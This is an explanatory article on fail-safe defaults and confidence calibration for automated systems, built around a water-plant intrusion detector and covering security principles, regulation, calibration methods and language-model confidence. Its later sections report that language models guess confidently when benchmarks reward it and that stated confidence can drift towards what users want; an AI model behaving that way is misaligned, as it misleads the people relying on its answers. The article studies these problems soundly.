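# Fail-safe defaults for autonomous systems: what to do when a model's confidence is low

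## What a fail-safe default is

A fail-safe default is the response that designers choose in advance for when an automatic system breaks down or cannot determine what is happening, because they expect it to do the least harm. The idea is much older than artificial intelligence. On a train with air brakes, pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. On a shared computer, a user who is not on a file's access list cannot open it. Machine learning models often return answers with middling confidence scores, so someone has to decide beforehand what the system does with them. A common rule of thumb is that when confidence is low, the system should take the less disruptive option. This rule is often sound, but following it sometimes causes harm.

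Suppose software at a water treatment plant monitors traffic to the controllers, the small industrial computers that open valves and run dosing pumps. Engineers use the term operational technology for the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as power grids and water plants. The software flags a controller that an intruder may have hijacked, with a confidence of 0.6. It could log the event, alert the operator on shift, or cut the controller off from the network. Cutting it off would shut out any intruder, but might also leave a chlorine pump running at whatever rate it last received.

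The 0.6 is a confidence score, a number that a model attaches to its output to indicate how likely the output is to be right. It is a 60% probability only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the outputs with that score turn out to be right. The plant's engineers set a threshold for each action, which is the score above which the system may take that action. For example, the thresholds might be 0.3 for a log entry, 0.5 for an alert and 0.95 for a cut-off. The gate is the rule that compares the score with those thresholds to determine which response the system may make. With these invented numbers, the system wakes the operator at 0.6 and leaves the controller connected.

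If there was no intruder, the alert was a false positive, an alarm or action when nothing was wrong. If there was an intruder and the score had come out at 0.2, the plant would have had a false negative, a missed case. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. The number of each depends heavily on the base rate, the proportion of examined cases that contain what the system is looking for. Suppose the software examines 100,000 controller sessions in a year and intruders are behind 10 of them. It catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 1,000 sessions, so fewer than one flag in a hundred points to an intruder. If every flag triggered the cut-off, the plant would disconnect controllers nearly three times a day, almost always when there was no intruder.

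### The range of responses

The plant has more than three options. The table orders them by how much they disrupt if the model is mistaken.

| Response | At the water plant | If there was no intruder | If there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The software records the event and changes nothing | Almost no cost | Nobody knows until someone reads the log |
| Alert | The software notifies the operator | A few minutes of attention, and a little less trust in the next alert | The outcome depends on how fast the operator reacts |
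| Ask | The software proposes a cut-off and waits for approval | An interruption and a decision to make | The intruder keeps access while the question waits |
| Restrict | The software blocks changes to dosing limits and lets routine traffic through | An engineer with a good reason cannot change a setting | The intruder can look around but cannot change the dose limits |
| Act reversibly | The software disconnects the controller, and staff can reconnect it | The plant loses remote control for a while | The attack stops, unless the intruder has another way in |
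| Act irreversibly | The software wipes the controller's memory | The plant loses settings and records for good | The attack may stop, and the evidence goes too |

The last three rows are disruptive actions, which are automatic steps that interrupt, restrict or harm someone or something if they are mistaken. A system in alert-only mode logs what it detects and sends alerts, but changes nothing itself. A system abstains when it openly withholds an answer or action by declining, asking or handing over.

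The order is less fixed than it looks in a table. Disconnecting a controller is reversible only until the tank it manages overflows. Asking the operator also requires a second default, because the operator may not answer. If no answer comes, software that waits forever has in effect only logged the question, and software that disconnects the controller after five minutes has only delayed the disconnection.

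### Two meanings of "safe"

In computer security, the standard reference on fail-safe defaults is Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It sets out eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which asks designers to refuse access to stored information unless someone has explicitly granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Levchenko (2017) reproduces the original page in a set of lecture slides, *Principles*.

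They gave two main reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will overlook some objects, and an overlooked object is safer if access to it is denied. Second, mistakes are easier to detect. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, which is soon noticed, while a faulty mechanism for keeping people out tends to let the wrong ones in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

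Refusal was safe, then, partly because people complained when they were wrongly refused, which exposed the mistake. This reasoning applies poorly to a detector. When the plant's software wrongly stays quiet, nobody complains, because a missed intruder looks just like an ordinary night, so silence is the dangerous way to fail by Saltzer and Schroeder's test.

Safety engineers call a machine fail-safe if its failure leaves the physical world in a harmless state, as the train brake's does. The two traditions can give opposite advice about the same controller. Someone who denies by default would disconnect any session not shown to be legitimate, so at a score of 0.6 they would rank disconnection near the top of the list. A safety engineer would first ask what the chlorine pump does when its controller drops off the network. Neither of them starts from how disruptive the response is.

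In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Fabio Massacci, a security researcher at the University of Trento, traces the clash to an unstated assumption in the 1975 paper. Massacci argues that Saltzer and Schroeder could treat "access denied" as a safe state because they assumed that a system's purpose was the use of information. In that case, a user whose request fails still has everything she had before, so the refusal does no harm. But when software controls physical objects, a refused request can leave a person unable to correct a misbehaving machine.

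Massacci's clearest case comes from Lappeenranta in Finland, where attackers flooded the internet connection of a heating system. The heaters lost contact with their remote server and rebooted to restore it. When that failed, they kept rebooting, and this loop, rather than the flood itself, eventually shut the heating down. Residents had a freezing week until the system was manually disconnected and then reconnected behind a firewall. A reboot is one of the mildest responses to a lost connection that an engineer could choose. Massacci's article is a short opinion piece based on a few cases, so it shows that a refusal or a harmless-looking default can be unsafe in a physical system, but not how often this happens.

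### Fail-open, fail-closed and fail-operational

A door with an electric lock has to do something when the power fails. If it locks, it is fail-closed: the failure blocks passage. If it unlocks, it is fail-open: the failure lets people through. The owner of a server room would like the first and anyone inside during a fire would like the second. (The words shift between trades. An open valve lets water through, while an open electrical switch stops the current.)

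For workplace exits, US regulators give priority to letting people out. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA's) *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* bars any device on an exit door that could restrict emergency use if the device fails. Answering a 1981 inquiry, reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Electronic door opening device used with a security system*, OSHA said that a security lock released by a floor pad appeared to comply, provided that the pad system or the locks would open during a power failure.

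The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) makes an exception for mental, penal or correctional facilities. An employer there may lock an exit door from the inside, a default that could trap people, but only if supervisory staff are continuously on duty and the employer has a plan to remove the occupants in an emergency.

A door can sometimes keep outsiders out without trapping the people inside. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with an alarmed emergency exit in a shop. Outsiders cannot come in through it, insiders may use it only in an emergency, and the alarm draws attention to misuse.

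"Fail safe" can have opposite meanings. Slade (2006), in *Dictionary of Information Security*, notes that security people sometimes take it to mean a tendency to fail open, so that access continues even for some who should not have it. Yet Massacci cites a 2012 revision of the Saltzer and Schroeder list that renamed the principle of fail-safe defaults "deny by default". A specification for a "fail-safe" lock could therefore result in a lock that opens on failure or one that stays locked. Naming the intended state (locked, unlocked, running, stopped) avoids the problem.

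For some systems, neither blocking an action nor letting it through is good enough. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. A fail-operational system keeps doing its job after a failure, perhaps at a reduced level, usually because a second unit takes over. This requires duplicate equipment, and two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake. Where there is a tolerable stopping point, designers can plan a fallback state, which the system enters when it can no longer do its task reliably. Engineers of automated vehicles call this a minimal risk condition.

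All these terms were developed to deal with failure, but a confidence score of 0.6 is not a failure. A building can tolerate a disruptive response to power cuts because they are rare and obvious. The plant's detector may return middling scores every night while working as designed, so a default triggered by those scores would be a large part of the plant's normal operation.

### What the 2025 joint guidance asks for

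The most direct official advice for such a plant is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with seven other bodies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

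The agencies want failsafe mechanisms that let an AI system "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". In practice, every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should add the new failure states, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to their existing safety and incident procedures. They should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs fall below performance and safety limits.

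CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need to take over when it fails. The agencies recommend training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings or their own senses.

The agencies are even more cautious about AI that actively controls physical infrastructure. They advise operators to limit such control without a human in the loop, both for safety and because an AI system may be too slow for the process. When AI influences control directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the agencies suggest building in points where a person must step in, triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state. They say large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions"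 in such infrastructure.

The agencies also say operators should know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. The invented plant above has 1,000 false positives and 9 true positives. The agencies list alarm errors among the main risks of AI in these settings because such errors can cause needless downtime and distract operators into making mistakes.

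The guidance does not specify a confidence level below which an AI system must not act, a false-alarm rate that is too high, or a performance figure that should trigger the return to conventional control. In its worked example, a fictional operator wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The requirements include a cap of 80% on network bandwidth, a 25% cut in downtime and a 15% cut in maintenance costs, but erroneous alarms need only be "rare", with enough context for staff to act on them.

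Leaving out a threshold is defensible because, as the agencies observe, each sector has its own safe states, and a threshold that suits a generator could be dangerous for chlorine dosing. But the agencies also give no method for working one out. The limits they describe seem to concern whether the AI system as a whole still performs well enough to keep. Their guidance, which is voluntary, offers little help when a working detector returns 0.6 for one controller on one night, beyond a general preference for having a person decide.

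### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act legally requires the systems it classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

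The Act is less strict about fail-safe plans, which it permits but does not require. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and robustness "may be achieved" through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, describes such plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies appear or when it leaves predetermined boundaries. As with the stop button, the drafters assumed that a safe way to stop exists, but it is hard to say what that would be for the heating in Lappeenranta in winter.

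Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on 24 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to a list of sensitive uses that includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU product-safety laws. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

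It is doubtful that the water plant's detector would count as high-risk. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems*, 2026). The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists an AI pressure sensor for drinking water as in scope, but excludes a tool that watches an electricity grid's network for intruders and alerts security staff, partly because the tool operates independently of the systems that control the grid.

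An alert-only detector at the water plant looks much like that excluded tool. A detector that can disconnect a controller differs because it acts on the equipment that runs the pumps, and the Act defines safety components to include those whose malfunction endangers health and safety. Letting the same model act could therefore bring it under Articles 14 and 15, unless regulators decide that its purpose is still purely cybersecurity. The Commission's examples do not include a cybersecurity tool that can disconnect equipment.

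## Turning a model's score into a probability

The thresholds at the water plant make sense only if a score of 0.6 means roughly the same thing each time it appears. Standard neural network training doesn't guarantee this.

The last thing a typical detector computes is a logit, a number that runs from strongly negative (harmless) to strongly positive (an intruder). A fixed formula called the sigmoid then squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1:

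score = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit))

The sigmoid function turns a logit of 0 into 0.5 and a logit of 2.2 into 0.90. It maps every logit to a number between 0 and 1, even a badly inflated one, so the result may not be an accurate probability.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the standard explanation of how training can inflate logits. Training penalises a network for assigning a low probability to the right answer. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the penalty can still fall if its confidence in those answers rises, so the logits keep growing. The network still makes mistakes on new examples, but with inflated confidence.

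### Measuring calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(the output is right | score = p) = p

For a detector that scores only the chance of an intrusion, an output counts as right when there is an intruder. Few cases share exactly the same score, so engineers group the scores into bins, often 10 or 15, and compare each bin's average score with the share of its outputs that were right.

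A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of correct outputs on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Suppose a model gives 1,000 outputs a score of 0.9, and 700 of them are correct. The point for that bin is at 0.7 on the vertical axis, 0.2 below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident at that score.

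Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |share right − average score|

If the same model also gives 4,000 outputs a score of 0.6, and 2,400 of those are right, the second gap is zero. The ECE is then (1,000 / 5,000) × 0.2 + (4,000 / 5,000) × 0 = 0.04. The maximum calibration error, the largest gap, is 0.2.

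The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's score and what happened, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so it needs no bins. For the 1,000 outputs scored 0.9, it is (700 × 0.1² + 300 × 0.9²) / 1,000 = 0.25. If the model had scored them all 0.7, the result would have been 0.21. The calibration gap accounts for the difference of 0.04. The other 0.21 remains because the model's scores don't separate the 700 right outputs from the 300 wrong ones.

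This second component matters because a useless model can be perfectly calibrated. With 10 intruders in 100,000 sessions, a detector that gives every session a score of 0.0001 has an ECE of zero but doesn't distinguish intruders from other users. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to judging methods by calibration error alone, and instead ranks them by how much they improve the Brier score. The Brier score still needs a baseline when intruders are this rare, because the useless detector's score of about 0.0001 looks excellent unless it is compared with a working detector's.

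### Rescaling the scores

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which leaves the model alone and adjusts its logits:

1. Engineers freeze the trained model and run it on labelled cases that it did not see in training.
2. They search for the single number T, the temperature, that makes the rescaled scores fit those labels best. The usual measure of fit is log loss, the average of −log(probability given to what actually happened).
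3. From then on, the system divides every new logit by T before applying the sigmoid.

Dividing a logit of 2.2 by a temperature of T = 2 gives 1.1, which lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.75. A temperature above 1 moves scores towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves them away from it.

For a yes-or-no detector, temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it doesn't make the detector better at separating intruders from engineers. But it can change which sessions the system disconnects. If the plant keeps its cut-off threshold at 0.95 after rescaling with T = 2, a session needs an original score of more than 0.997 to trigger a disconnection. Anyone who recalibrates a model whose score is checked against a threshold therefore has to revisit that threshold too.

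Temperature scaling cannot move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it works poorly for a detector whose scores are all too high because intruders are rarer at the plant than in the training data. Platt scaling, an older method, can correct this shift because it adds a constant to the logit as well as multiplying it by one.

Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions. It sorts the labelled cases by score and fits a step function that never decreases, where each step's height is the share of correct outputs in that range of scores. If outputs scored between 0.85 and 0.95 were correct 70% of the time, those scores might all become 0.7. This method can correct irregular errors in the scores, but it can also fit random variation in a small sample. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025) reports that, in a test on faults in a space launcher's engine electronics,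 isotonic regression lowered the expected calibration error but significantly raised the maximum error.

Guo and colleagues concluded in 2017 that modern networks were overconfident and that temperature scaling was usually enough to correct this. For one 110-layer network that sorted small images into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 16.5% to 1.3%, while isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%.

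Later work complicates both conclusions. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several newer image models were underconfident on familiar data. One, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. Berta and colleagues compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments. Smooth curves with few parameters, such as Platt scaling, did best on yes-or-no tasks, and staircase-shaped corrections often made predictions worse overall. For classical models on tabular data, no method consistently beat leaving the scores unchanged.

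### Capping the rate of wrongful action

A plant manager deciding whether to let software disconnect controllers may care less about whether a score of 0.6 means a 60% probability than about how often the software will disconnect a harmless session. Conformal methods can put a limit on that rate even if the scores are not probabilities.

Suppose the manager will accept a wrongful cut-off in at most 1% of harmless sessions. Engineers collect 999 calibration sessions they know are harmless, score them with the frozen model, and set the threshold at the tenth-highest score, so at most 9 of those sessions exceed it. The system may act on a new session only if it scores above the threshold.

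To see why this works, add one new harmless session to the 999. If nothing distinguishes it from the others, it is equally likely to hold any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. It triggers the cut-off only if it lands in the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower the chance, because the system does not act on a score equal to the threshold. The general rule uses a conformal p-value,

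p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration cases. The system acts only if p is no greater than the chosen limit. Here p is a statement about rank among harmless cases, and a p of 0.01 does not mean a 99% chance of an intruder.

The argument assumes exchangeability, which *MultiRisk* (2025) informally describes as the data points being equally likely to come in any order. Independent draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. Sessions recorded in spring may not be exchangeable with summer sessions if the plant has new pumps and a new maintenance contractor by then.

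Even when the assumption holds, the limit covers less than a manager might think:

- It applies to harmless sessions, not to cut-offs, so a 1% limit still permits the plant's 1,000 or so wrongful disconnections a year. Getting down to ten would take a limit of 0.01% and at least 9,999 calibration sessions, since p can never be smaller than 1 / (n + 1).
- It is an average over possible calibration samples as well as new cases, a point that *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes about the same test. With 999 independent cases, a true rate anywhere from 0.7% to 1.3% would be unremarkable.
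- It permits a rate far above 1% for one group, such as night-shift engineers, if other groups bring the average down.
- It places no limit on missed intruders.

A conformal gate can miss many cases. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a collection of 39,935 public emails, with 2,000 legitimate ones reserved for calibration. The gate let an email through if its p-value was above 0.10, sent it to an analyst or a specialist if the value was lower, and blocked it, reversibly, only at 0.005 or below.

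With a 1% limit on legitimate emails wrongly flagged, an ordinary threshold on scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 4.0% of them. The conformal threshold cut this to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, a language model since superseded, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, and Bista and colleagues said they would reject that scorer. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed nothing for either model. Each had returned only ten or eleven distinct scores, which left few places to set the threshold.

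The same method can limit the opposite error. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates on actions that caused a spill, so that the system accepts at most a chosen share of such actions. A fallback controller takes over when the predicted risk is too high. Plant operators who worry more about missed intruders than needless disconnections could calibrate on known intrusions in the same way, but ten intrusions a year are too few.

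### Answering only some of the cases

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers.

Suppose engineers sort 1,000 outputs by confidence. The top 500 contain 10 errors, the top 800 contain 40, and the full 1,000 contain 100. The selective risk, or error rate among the outputs kept, is 2% at 50% coverage, 5% at 80% and 10% at 100%. Plotting these pairs for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. An operator who accepts a 5% error rate can see from the curve that 200 cases have to go elsewhere. Those 200 contain 60 of the 100 errors, so the model was wrong on 30% of the cases passed on.

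A model with mediocre overall accuracy can still be useful if it is more accurate when it is more confident. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) evaluated Jev, a commercial decision model, as a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems. Keeping only the more confident half of its decisions raised its median accuracy across benchmarks from 79.3% to 93.3%.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that selective risk is unsuited to such averaging. In practice, the curve itself is also more useful to an operator, because the system will run at only one or two points on it.

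How well selective prediction works depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their values. Temperature scaling keeps a yes-or-no detector's scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the detector's risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the fraction of inputs the model answers. If errors are equally common among the model's confident and unconfident outputs, abstaining on the unconfident ones doesn't lower the error rate on the rest, and rescaling the scores won't change that.

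### Errors that an average hides

The highest scores trigger the most disruptive actions, but very few cases may score that high. Suppose 50 of the plant's 100,000 sessions score about 0.96, and 5 of those 50 involve an intruder. The gap in that bin is large, at 0.86, but it adds only (50 / 100,000) × 0.86 = 0.00043 to the ECE. The detector could have an ECE below 0.001 and still be wrong in nine out of ten disconnections. Engineers need to check calibration separately above each action threshold, though with 50 cases a year it will take a long time to collect enough data.

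Overconfidence on some inputs can also cancel out underconfidence on others in an overall reliability diagram. In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) built an artificial dataset with three clusters of inputs and made the model overconfident on one, underconfident on another and calibrated on the third. The overall diagram looked close to calibrated. They then tested twelve language models on four real benchmarks and found hidden groups of inputs with over- or underconfidence in many, but not all, of the model and benchmark combinations.

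Jev is a product with this problem. Its ECE was only 0.047 when pooled over all benchmarks, but the median within a single benchmark was 0.168. Sampling noise alone would have produced a median of 0.074 in a perfectly calibrated model. *Just Ask Jev* attributes the error to base rates, since the model ranked cases well but its average score did not follow how common the problem was in each benchmark. A plant is more like one benchmark than like the pool, so a vendor's pooled ECE may be a poor guide to the model's calibration there.

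### Unfamiliar inputs

Models often give high confidence scores to new kinds of input, so the rule of thumb about low confidence can miss them. A classifier has to divide its probability among the classes it was built with, and a new kind of attack may resemble ordinary traffic on every feature the classifier measures.

Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, tested this with an intrusion detector by removing one family of attacks at a time from the training data and then showing the detector that family. On one public dataset, abstention worked. When the detector had to abstain below a confidence of 0.99, it abstained on 97.3% of the unseen attacks. On a second dataset, the same threshold caught only 17.8%. In five of the seven attack families there, the median confidence was 0.999 or higher, and the detector labelled most of the unseen attacks as normal traffic. (Two of the seven families had five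 test cases or fewer, so the averages are rough.)

The second dataset looked safer before the attacks arrived, since the detector's expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar traffic was at most 0.001. But a gate that triggers on low confidence would have let most of these attacks through without an alert, because the detector's confidence was high.

### When conditions change

All the methods above learn from a sample that goes out of date. The ECE of 0.001 came from a test in which Santillana mixed traffic from all five days of recording before splitting it into training and test data. When the test traffic came from a later day than the training traffic, the ECE rose to between 0.39 and 0.45 for every supervised method, including the simpler baselines. The later day included port scans, an attack family absent from the training data. Mixing the days had hidden this problem because it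 let the methods train on traffic from every day, whereas an operator can train only on past traffic.

In *Stress-Testing Structure-Aware Calibration of Malware Graph Neural Networks under Type Shift*, Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked whether calibrating on known threats helps with new ones. They used 5,000 Android programs, some harmless and the rest from four types of malware. In each run they withheld one type, trained a detector on the others, and fitted several calibration methods on 200 further programs of the known types. They did this with three random starting points for each withheld type, making 12 runs. They then tested each detector on 800 programs of the known types, and on 400 programs that were half harmless and half the withheld malware. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

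| Calibration method | Known types | Withheld type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.267 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.175 | 0.270 |
| Platt scaling | 0.153 | 0.296 |
| Platt scaling plus eight measurements of program structure | 0.140 | 0.317 |

The ranking of the methods reversed on the new, withheld type of malware, so those that had helped most on known malware did the most damage. All four did worse on the new type than a model that always answers 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25. Abstaining when confidence was low would not have helped the uncalibrated detector either, because its confidence on this type was no better than chance at separating right outputs from wrong ones.

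Some of the damage probably comes from a changed base rate. Malware made up three quarters of the calibration programs but only half of the programs in the second test, and Platt scaling builds the calibration set's proportion into its correction. The detector also performed poorly before calibration, with 58% accuracy on the withheld type. The experiment is better evidence that calibration can do harm than of how much harm it usually does.

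Zhu and colleagues also added eight more structural measurements to the calibrator, which raised the number of wrong outputs with a confidence of at least 0.9 to 43 per 400 programs. Falling back to the simpler calibrator whenever a program's structure looked unusual cut this to 33. Using the simpler calibrator throughout would have worked just as well, with 32.

Hekler and colleagues found a similar reversal in images. They calibrated six models on ordinary photographs and tested them on 97 altered or more difficult versions of the same benchmark, with changes such as fog, blur and compression. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling worsened the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption. The uncalibrated model was underconfident on clean images, so its confidence was closer to its accuracy when harder images made it less accurate. Calibration had raised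 its confidence to match its accuracy on clean images, which made it too high for the corrupted ones.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks. They found that adding a few unrelated images to the calibration set, about a tenth of its size, made single models better calibrated under real-world changes in the data, but often worsened calibration on familiar data. It also tended to worsen calibration when several models' predictions were combined. For a system that relies on a single model and takes disruptive action, adding the images may still be worthwhile if the extra error on familiar data is underconfidence.

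Conformal limits also weaken when the data change, but by a bounded amount. If the total variation distance between the new harmless cases and the calibration cases is ε, the limit rises from 1% to at most 1% + ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two sources. When Bista and colleagues calibrated one model on legitimate emails from one archive and tested it on another, the false-positive rate was 2.1% instead of 1%. They advise collecting at least 1,000 fresh legitimate examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or its prompt.

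Knowing when to recalibrate is harder. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes two monitors. One recomputes the ECE as labels arrive. The other needs no labels and compares the model's average uncertainty with that of a reference period. The second would have missed most of Santillana's unseen attacks, because the detector classified them with high confidence. The first depends on someone finding out what really happened. At the water plant, harmless sessions are plentiful, so engineers could update a limit on wrongful cut-offs every month, provided that the sessions they take to be harmless include no undetected intrusions. With ten intrusions a year, they would have very little data to check whether the detector still catches them.

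## How language models express confidence

An intrusion detector computes one logit per session, so engineers know which number to calibrate. A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), computing a probability for every possible next token at each step, but it doesn't compute a single number for the whole answer. Suppose staff at the water plant ask a language model to read last night's logs and say who raised the chlorine limit, and it answers "the contractor". Engineers need a way to get a confidence score for that answer before they can gate it.

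### Four ways to get a score

The score that needs the least computation is the product of the token probabilities, which the model has already computed. Some commercial services don't expose these probabilities, and the product measures how likely the exact wording is, rather than the claim. If the model gives 0.45 to "the contractor" and 0.45 to "a contractor did it", either answer scores 0.45, although the model gives the contractor 0.9 in total. Long answers also score low, since twenty tokens at 0.95 each multiply to 0.36. Engineers can take the geometric mean per token instead, but then one doubtful word has little effect on the score. Nineteen tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.3 have a geometric mean of 0.93.

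A second option is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works with any model and adds about a line of output. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a taxonomy built on 120 papers, that models tend to give high, round numbers, that the phrasing of the request affects these numbers, and that the answers can drift towards what the user seems to want. The number is also generated text, and it can be right on average while revealing little about how the model arrived at a particular answer.

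Engineers can also put the same question to the model several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy does this by meaning:

1. The model answers the question, say, ten times.
2. Another model groups answers that imply each other, so "the contractor" and "a contractor did it" count as one.
3. The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers.

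If six of the ten answers name the contractor, three the night engineer and one an intruder, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. The method requires generating ten answers and comparing them, and it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. It is also hard to apply to actions. Lin and colleagues point out that different database queries may return the same result, and that a command may have different effects if it is run again an hour later. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't safely be repeated ten times to check whether the model is consistent.

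The remaining approach is to train something else to judge the answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is right. It takes very little compute to run, but engineers need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't give. Lin and colleagues found no study in their collection that tested whether a probe trained on factual questions can also judge actions in a long task. A second language model can judge the answer from the text alone, but this requires another model call. It is likely to miss errors that both models make, especially if they had similar training.

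A confidence score, such as 0.6, may not show why the model is unsure. If the request was ambiguous, the model should ask the user what they meant. If the model lacks a fact, it should look it up, since asking the user may not help.

### Why training rewards guessing

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text, which tends to make their token probabilities fairly well calibrated. Developers then tune them to be useful assistants, and this can make the calibration worse. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the tests developers use to choose between models.

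Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns zero, so guessing always gives a better expected score. Of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and only minimally. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

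Taking points away for errors changes the incentive. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs 3. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

which is positive only when p is above 0.75. At 0.6, answering loses 0.6 points on average, and at 0.9 it gains 0.6. In general, a penalty of L makes answering worthwhile above L / (1 + L), so a penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50% and a penalty of 9 to one of 90%.

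Kalai and colleagues tested whether models adjust how often they abstain when told the scoring rule. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four leading models from 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) and stated the rule in each question. The models abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. With penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

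They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers are inconsistent. When the questions did not mention the scoring, this reduced GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, and its right answers from 49% to 42%. With a penalty of 1 for each error, its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy because the model got fewer questions right.

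### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can also train a model's stated confidence directly. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards the kinds of answers that received higher rewards. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, the model receives the same reward whatever confidence it states.

One way to make it count is to use the Brier score as the reward, with a minus sign so that higher is better. A model that states a confidence of c then earns on average

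−p(1 − c)² − (1 − p)c²

The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, c, equals p, its true chance of being right. A reward with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

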